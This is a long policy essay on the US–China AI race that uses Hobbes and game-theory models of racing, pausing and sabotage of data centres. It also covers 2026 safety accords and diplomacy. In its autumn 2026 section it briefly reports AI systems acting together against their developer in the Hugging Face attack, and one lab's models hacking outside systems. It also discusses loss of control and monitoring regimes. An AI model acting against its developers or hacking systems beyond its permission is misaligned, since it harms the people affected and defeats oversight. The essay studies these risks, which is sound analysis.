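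American officials and executives disagree about what losing the AI race would mean. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country that lost this contest would have fewer customers and less influence, but it would still be independent.

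Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that a Chinese lead in AI was a bigger risk than any danger to safety or jobs, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). On 8 September, at an event held by the right-wing news site Breitbart, he said that if China won there would be "no day after tomorrow" for the United States. He added, according to Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026), that nothing else would matter once China had pulled away, and that even a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield could not protect the country.

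Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, thinks recursive self-improvement could stop a country that fell behind in AI from ever catching up. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column by Thiessen (17 September 2026), quotes him as saying, "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable". By contrast, if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. Brose wants AI developers to be as careful as possible but not to slow down. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, expects whoever has the best models and infrastructure to "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century" (*The US-China AI war heats up*, Washington Examiner).

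It is hard to tell how many officials believe this. Sina Finance cites analysts who thought Bessent's September remark was aimed at Americans who oppose large data centres. The administration's actions are mixed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful chip, which seems inconsistent with believing that a Chinese victory would end the United States. Officials who supported the sale could answer that it would keep China dependent on American technology. The government also restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in November 2026. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea that artificial general intelligence is imminent "a distraction".

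The two governments also have some hope of agreement. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in which the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

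None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said that month that he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" (The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*). Bessent had argued in June that China was willing to talk only because America was ahead. If both governments reasoned like this, each would want to be ahead before agreeing to anything.

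The American public seems less willing to put speed first. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, about four in five adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only about one in ten preferred speed. But some respondents might have answered differently if they had expected the slowdown to give China the lead.

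### Whether China is in the same race

Chinese officials describe AI mainly as a way to improve the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of AI lobbying, finds no mention of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using the technology. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence translates more closely as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a useful tool more than a machine that outdoes people at everything.

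Chinese diplomats talk about cooperation, though they would probably do so whatever their government was planning. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries needed to work together to improve how the world governs AI. In November Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said cooperation might not solve every problem but "none can be resolved without it".

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for research on general AI, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize,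 think a general AI would need a body to act in the physical world. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees little sign in China of the American story that one heroic lab will reach the frontier and begin a new era.

A government with a secret programme might publish the same plans and send out the same diplomats. Computing power is harder to hide, and Transformer reports no move by Beijing to pool the country's chips for one large project. This is fairly good evidence that China wasn't racing to superintelligence in early 2026, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw the United States getting close. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that China's military and security agencies have wanted AI for attack and defence for years. In September, according to the White House, Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence"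 in place of "artificial intelligence", but that is Trump's preferred term for the whole technology, so Xi's agreement is weak evidence about Chinese goals.

The Americans who fear losing a race to superintelligence may therefore fear a rival with a different goal. But Chinese leaders can respond to that fear without sharing it. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A Chinese official who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would still notice that the Americans were spending enormous sums to get it and calling their aim dominance.

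### How a race for rank becomes a danger to life

If a lead in AI would let one country rule all the others, a country that is behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case against racing on this incentive in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat every other army, and that governments are well informed and want above all to survive. They then ask what a rival that believed the same things would do.

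Such a rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards nothing could deter the United States. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not start a full nuclear war over damaged hardware. American writers have given it grounds for alarm. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

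They find only three ways in which a country could race without a serious risk of such an attack, and each has a problem:

| The country could race safely if | The problem |
|---|---|
| Its rival doesn't realise what superintelligence could do | Then the rival isn't racing, and there is no need to beat it |
| It can keep the project secret | The project needs vast amounts of electricity, chips and staff, which spies can notice |
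| Its rival expects to win | Then the race is very close, and neither side has time to spare for safety |

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the leader's models may feel that it has to attack. If the rival can steal them, it keeps up and the leader gains little by racing. Putting everything in one heavily guarded place would make theft harder but would also give the rival a single target.

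Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which players who fell behind regularly went to war. Those players risked nothing by fighting, though, and real governments have been more careful with nuclear powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they never attacked it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government may therefore end up accepting a rival's weapon that it had called intolerable.

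Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. The numbers printed in their paper give 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. This must be a slip, because it would make holding back the best choice in every case, and they say that a state should race if its rival does. With those two numbers exchanged, the game looks like this:

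| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. The state should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%, so it needs very little trust. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, set here at 2. A government that put that payoff at 9 would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. A government that put it above 10 would be back in the prisoner's dilemma and would race however much it trusted the other side.

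Katzke and Futerman set that number low because the winner might be attacked, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to the few people who command it. People who want to race generally think they can manage those dangers, so they set the number higher. The argument also does not apply to anyone racing for customers, since an ordinary commercial lead would not give China a reason to bomb a data centre.

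Their remedy is an agreement that each side can verify. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this has become less plausible since 2024. In late 2026 the labs closest to automating AI research also sell chatbots, and an inspector who counted their chips from outside could not tell what they were being used for.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

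*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They also expect a rival to attack any bid for world domination, but they hope the threat of attack will keep everyone from making one. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

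The argument starts from a world without a common power, where states compete mostly out of what Hobbes called diffidence. If one state builds superintelligence and controls it, the others are at its mercy. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. In either case, its rivals have reason to disable the project. They could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, and only if those failed turn to open cyberattacks, then missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

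The threat of sabotage would give states something like the equality of Hobbes's people, since even a much weaker country could ruin a stronger one's project. But Hobbes's people risk death, while a country can survive the loss of a data centre and build another, so Hampton's point about neighbours who meet repeatedly would apply. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the damage by putting data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance how each kind of attack will be understood. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

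The Lowy Institute's article on the nuclear comparison objects that this kind of deterrence fails if the first to finish wins for good. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can win. If a state believes it could win by finishing first, the threat of sabotage may make it hurry and switch on an unsafe system before anyone can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a large project takes too long to finish before rivals can intervene. They may be right about building data centres, but software could improve suddenly in a data centre that already exists.

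A rival would also have to recognise when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no agreed test for when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for domination. A nervous government might attack too early for fear of being too late. Hendrycks and colleagues count on attacks by rivals to prevent a disaster, but Katzke and Futerman fear the same attacks will start a war. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas probably would, though hacking a cooling system might not.

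Deterrence also requires that the rival care enough to make the threat. If Chinese leaders think of AI as something like electricity, they have no reason to risk a war to stop an American lab. The plan would work best if both governments believed that the winner takes all, so its supporters have some reason to spread that belief, even though it makes the race dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armies want dangerous capabilities and because a treaty that nobody can check would be "toothless". This is a serious objection to relying on trust, but their own plan needs spies who can tell what a rival is building. A government that knows enough to choose a target could probably also catch some kinds of cheating. Each side would still need much better information to be sure that a permitted data centre was not being used for forbidden research.

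### Who gains from the belief

In chapter 47 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes praises a Roman judge who, when witnesses were not enough, asked *cui bono* ("who profits?"). Hobbes used the question against the clergy, and Transformer raises much the same question about AI companies. American alarm began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

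Since then companies have used the race to argue for very different policies:

| Company | What it wanted | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Government contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of a California bill that required safety tests | Lower costs for the AI companies it invests in |
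| OpenAI | More data centres and looser copyright rules | Cheaper computing and training data |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | More sales to China |

Anthropic and Nvidia hold incompatible positions on exports, but each says its policy would help America win. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, in support of every policy it proposed. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon started a hedge fund to invest in energy, chips and data centres. The publication Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

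The safety rules proposed so far would probably not hand China the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. That is a rough guess by a writer who favours such rules, but even five times that effect would be small compared with the American advantage in computing power.

People who profit from a belief can still be right. Doctors earn a living from real diseases, and a company that builds AI may understand the technology better than its critics do. Some believers also held their views before they had much to gain. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which restricted chip exports in 2022. He had moved to Anthropic by December 2025, when he told the Senate that access to chips was the most important thing the United States could control in the race (Chhabra 2025). He also pointed out that Anthropic refused to serve companies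 with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. That policy loses it customers, although it also makes its models harder for Chinese rivals to copy.

Wang is a harder case. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he and his co-authors warned that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would provoke an attack. Both positions favour more military spending on AI, but in the second he at least told Washington something it might not have wanted to hear.

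Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that helped persuade Biden's officials that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes observes that people who don't understand the causes of things have to rely on the advice and authority of others. Most officials are in this position with AI. They can't look inside a Chinese lab, and few could judge for themselves whether a model is close to improving itself. So they rely on experts, many of whom work for the companies in the table. If the experts are wrong, it could be years before anyone in government is able to correct the error.

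The belief can do harm whatever the motives of the people who spread it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind Transformer's history, calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The policy analyst Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. A lobbyist in Washington could have contributed to that difficulty even if they only wanted cheaper training data.

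## Fear of losing weighed against fear of a catastrophe that spares no one

The belief that the winner takes all gives each rival a reason to hurry or to attack. Many people who hold it also believe that whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which could kill everyone, including its builders. This second belief should slow them down. Hobbes put the fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. If rivals fear losing control in the same way, that fear might lead them to an agreement that the fear of falling behind would not.

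### A death that everyone would share

A state that no rival could conquer would still not be safe from an AI that nobody could stop, and a careless lab in third place could kill everyone at the leading lab. In this respect, the builders of superintelligence would be equals in Hobbes's sense.

Countries could also avoid the danger together, whereas only one of them can be first. If nobody builds a system that might escape human control, everyone is safe from it.

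The main difference from Hobbes's case is the source of the danger. His farmer fears his neighbours, who will still be there if he puts down his weapons. Superintelligence is dangerous only if somebody builds it, so if every lab stopped, none would have to fear this danger from the others. That makes the escape simpler than the one Hobbes described, but it also makes a common power a less complete remedy. A world government could stop companies from racing and then lose control of its own AI. People also couldn't save their lives by surrendering, as Hobbes advised the defeated to do, unless the AI had some reason to spare them.

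A smaller accident, such as the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears, could hurt one country far more than another, and a rival whose networks survived might gain from it. Fear of losing control of AI closely resembles Hobbes's fear of violent death only when people expect the loss of control to kill or subjugate nearly everyone.

### How large the shared fear has to be

A government can fear defeat and extinction at the same time, so it has to weigh one against the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when the second fear should prevail. In their model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, and one of them eventually gets there first. For each state there are three possible outcomes:

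- A safe win pays 1.
- A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI, pays 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, and runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- A catastrophe pays −*C* to both states, whichever of them caused it.

A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *s* is the chance that a state would win safely, given that it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival, both are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The state's average payoff is then:

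P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The first half covers the cases in which the state wins, and the second half covers those in which its rival wins. Catastrophe appears in both because losing the race doesn't protect anyone from the winner's mistakes.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning because precautions take time. When technological uncertainty is low, the faster state nearly always wins, but luck matters more as uncertainty rises. Roussel and colleagues mostly set this uncertainty at 0.1. The racer's advantage is the risk it accepts divided by the uncertainty, or 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5 (the exponential of 1.5). A state that races while an equally capable rival pauses therefore wins about 82% of the time.

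The formula gives these chances for a state at parity with its rival:

| What the two states do | Safe win | Safe loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |

If the winner takes all and the rival is pausing, racing raises the state's chance of victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. The ratio of these increases is 1.59, so the state should pause too if *C* is at least 1.59, meaning that catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as far below total defeat as victory is above it.

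Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of victory by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, since its rival will probably win and may well lose control. It should pause only if *C* is at least 8.86.

The thresholds fall when defeat is less terrible:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | What a safe loss pays | Match a rival's pause if *C* is at least | Pause alone if *C* is at least |
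|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always match | 1.96 |

When *W* is 0.3, a state should match its rival's pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. Racing raises the state's average payoff by 0.195 through extra victories, but lowers it by 0.223 because there are fewer safe losses, each worth 0.7. Matching the pause is still the better choice whenever *W* is below about 0.39. So a state that expects to live well in second place needs hardly any fear of extinction to match its rival's pause.

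In the model, Bessent's remark that a Chinese victory would leave the United States "no day after tomorrow" treats defeat as the end of everything, which puts *W* at 1. Taken literally, it also puts *C* at 0, because a country that has already lost everything cannot lose more in a catastrophe. A government that believed this would always race. Hobbes, who advised conquered people to submit and live, would have considered extinction far worse than defeat.

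### When one state is ahead

When the two states are at parity and the winner takes all, each state's best choice depends on the size of *C*. Below 1.59, each should race whatever the other does. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each should pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this middle range the world of Trust, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Above 8.86, each should pause whatever the other does.

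A state in the world of Trust may need a good deal of trust in its rival before it pauses. If *C* is 3, pausing is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause too. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is only 11%. Both figures are illustrative, but they show that two arguments for restraint can be based on the same kind of game but require different levels of trust.

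A gap between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose the winner takes all, and the leader would win 73% of the time if both took the same precautions. The leader should then match a pause if *C* is at least 0.39, but the follower should match one only if *C* is at least 2.79. The follower has less to lose by racing, since it would probably come second anyway. In this model, a larger American lead would make the Americans more willing to pause and the Chinese less willing. Bessent, by contrast, thinks China talks only because America is ahead.

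If the leader is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time, it should pause whatever the follower does. The follower should still race unless *C* is at least 3.93, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. As in Hobbes, equality makes agreement easier.

### What the model leaves out

"Pause" is a misleading name for the cautious option. In the formula, one of the two states always reaches superintelligence, and after a mutual pause the winner's AI is certain to be safe. The choice is therefore between a fast race and a slow, perfectly careful one. Pausing would be worth less if a long pause still left a 5% chance of catastrophe because nobody had learned to control such systems. Roussel and colleagues also describe uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formula it affects only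 who gets there first.

The 15% risk is both the chance that a racing winner loses control and the basis for how much faster a racer goes. If the risk were 5%, a racer would gain less speed, so at parity with *W* at 1 a state should match a pause only if *C* was at least 2.93, but should pause alone if *C* was at least 5.16. A smaller danger would make joint restraint harder to justify and lone restraint easier. This result assumes that a racer gains more speed by accepting more danger. That may be wrong, because a lab might save a great deal of time by skipping one precaution that barely reduces the risk.

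The evidence for 15% is rather thin. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an older survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. These figures are compatible with 15%, but they don't establish it. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. They use a higher figure because they also count permanent loss of control.

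They acknowledge several other simplifications. The states choose only once, although real governments could start by pausing and later change their minds. There are only two competitors, and more would probably make a pause harder to sustain. A state can't continue building while spending more on safety, which is what most labs say they are doing. Both states know how far ahead or behind they are and put the same value on *C*. The race stops once one state wins, so a careless loser never finishes its own AI. The model also treats each government as one person, although presidents face elections and officials disagree.

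Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 AI safety order and new government institutes that test models. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so the trend is less steady among governments than among researchers. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. This affiliation does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the choice of 15%.

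### A pause in which nobody builds

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If only one side builds it, that side is certain to win the race. Losing is as bad as winning is good, and there is some chance *q* that the winner loses control and causes doom.

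Suppose doom is *d* times as bad as winning is good. If a side's rival is holding back, building is worth (1 − *q*) − *qd* to that side and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better when *q* is more than 1/(1 + *d*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below that threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. "Stag hunt" is another name for the trust dilemma, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

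The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the pessimists' view, building a superintelligence already amounts to using it. A country that had held back could not retaliate after its rival succeeded. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Both Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

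With a 15% risk, doom has to be 5.67 times as bad as winning is good. This is higher than Roussel and colleagues' 1.59 partly because the two scales have different zero points. In the essay, zero is the present situation, halfway between victory and defeat. Roussel and colleagues put zero at defeat and *W* at 1, and on their scale 5.67 becomes 2.33. The rest of the difference arises because their lone racer wins only 82% of the time, which makes racing less tempting.

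The more important difference between the two games is whether fear of losing can make either side break a pause that both are keeping. In the essay's game it can't, because nobody builds during a pause and so nobody loses. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a pause still ends with a winner, so a state that dreads losing needs a greater fear of catastrophe to stay in it. A ban on superintelligence resembles the essay's game, while a slowdown in which everyone keeps building resembles Roussel and colleagues' game and leaves much of the fear of falling behind in place.

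Even under a ban, the fear of losing affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and catastrophe is 20 times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 28% likely to do the same. That assumes losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 44%. By the essay's own account, the hard part is making sure the other side complies.

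### What people agreed to in autumn 2026

The events of late 2026 are a rough test of whether the shared fear moves people to make peace. The attack on Hugging Face in July hurt nobody, but it gave every lab a real example of AI systems acting together against their developer's intentions. Within about four months, the head of a leading lab had proposed slowing down, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China had started a dialogue.

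Amodei said he changed his mind about slowing down because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn much more from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

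His September plan has three steps. First, labs would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, to check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would need government help because competition law makes some of this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was binding immediately, and only on Anthropic, which has since begun working with such evaluators.

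Amodei limits the plan because he fears losing, and wants to gain time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". In November, he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted to keep chip export controls. He also proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so American labs could not slow down by a year or two on their own and still be ahead. They would need a longer lead or an agreement with China. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead but could also make China less willing to agree.

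The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, asks less of the labs. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports, each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
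2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It does not call for a slowdown. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

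The United States and China promised each other even less. Their new dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

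| Step | What it commits anyone to | If they don't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic gives outsiders access like an employee's | Anthropic breaks a public promise |
| Amodei's other two steps | Nobody to anything yet | Nothing to break |
| White House Accord | Six companies set up controls and audits | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments exchange views | Either can stop talking |
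| US–China incident channel | Both governments set up a line for reporting incidents | No announced consequence |

In September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models as fearmongering, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. In their speeches, Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes).

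So far, the shared fear has led rivals to talk and to accept some inspection, but not to slow down. Two governments would behave this way if they feared catastrophe but feared defeat more, or if they thought catastrophe unlikely. Amodei's position is easier to classify. He wants to slow down with others and refuses to let China get ahead, much as a player in the world of Trust would.

It may be too early to expect more. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should start talking regularly before there is an emergency. Regular talks could supply some of the trust that the models require. But if Amodei is right about the speed of progress, nine years between opening a hotline and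 agreeing on limits would be far too long.

### Whether people fear it enough

People in Hobbes's state of nature can see for themselves that a sword can kill, but whether AI could kill everyone is disputed. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Ordinary people seem more worried. In an October 2025 poll cited in the August essay, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday.

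People can disagree about a danger and still have reason to avoid it. Under the essay's formula, a government that saw only a 5% chance of doom should keep to a mutual ban if it thought doom was more than 19 times as bad as winning was good. Few people who thought carefully about the death of everyone in their country would think that ratio too high. But both governments have to reach this view, whereas suspicion on one side is enough to start a fight. If one government puts the danger at 15% and the other at 0.1%, the second may go on racing, and the first may then feel that it has to follow.

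Hobbes doubted that the greatest danger always causes the greatest fear. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he names two things people fear enough to keep their promises, invisible spirits and other men. The spirits are more powerful, but the fear of men is "commonly the greater fear". An escaped superintelligence is more like the spirits, because nobody has seen one, whereas an American official can read about a new Chinese model every month.

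An accident could make the danger more vivid without killing anyone, as the missile crisis did for nuclear war. The Hugging Face attack had some of this effect on the labs. Amodei admits that it is easy to dismiss, because it did little damage and happened at someone else's company. A worse accident would be harder to dismiss, but relying on one is risky, because people might not survive the first really frightening accident.

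Leaders may also discount a danger that lies beyond their time in office. The gains from a faster model arrive this quarter, while the catastrophe may come under a successor or not at all. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Hobbes described a similar failing in chapter 18, where he complained that people's passions magnify every small payment they have to make, while they lack the foresight "to see afar off the miseries that hang over them".

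Leaders have less excuse for discounting the danger if it is close. Amodei gives 6 to 12 months for his swarm of agents, which is well within a president's term or a chief executive's plans. Limited liability also cannot protect a lab's owners from a catastrophe that would kill them and their families too.

The fear of death can also make a leader hurry. A reader of the August essay pointed out that superintelligence might cure ageing, so building it quickly could save someone old or ill and let them live for a very long time. Amodei feels some of this urgency, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay would harm many patients as well as leaders. But for most people, a delay of a year or two would only slightly raise their chance of dying before a cure arrived, and it would be worth accepting if it removed a 15% chance of everyone dying.

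### The careful builder's excuse

Fear of a catastrophe can become a reason to build first. Suppose two labs have an even chance of winning if both race. Each puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it wins and 30% if its rival wins. Each therefore thinks the risk is 30% if it stands aside but only 17.5% if it races, so both will race for the sake of safety. They cannot both be right about which of them is more careful, and if each is as careless as its rival believes, the risk is 30% whoever wins.

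The natural reply is that this reasoning applies only to a rival who won't stop. If both labs stopped, neither would have a careless competitor to beat. Someone who races because others are reckless should therefore welcome a pause that outsiders can verify, and refusing one would suggest he had another motive. Evaluators inside each lab could also give better evidence of who is careful than the labs' opinions of themselves.

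Someone who favors building first can answer that a pause has to last, and it could fail in any year, in any country with enough chips. If the first well-controlled superintelligence could stop anyone from building a dangerous one, its owner would have removed the danger for good. This is a serious argument for eventually building such a system, if people can learn to control it. It is a much weaker argument for building it quickly, because the builder would have to be right about its own 5% estimate, and haste would leave it less time to find out.
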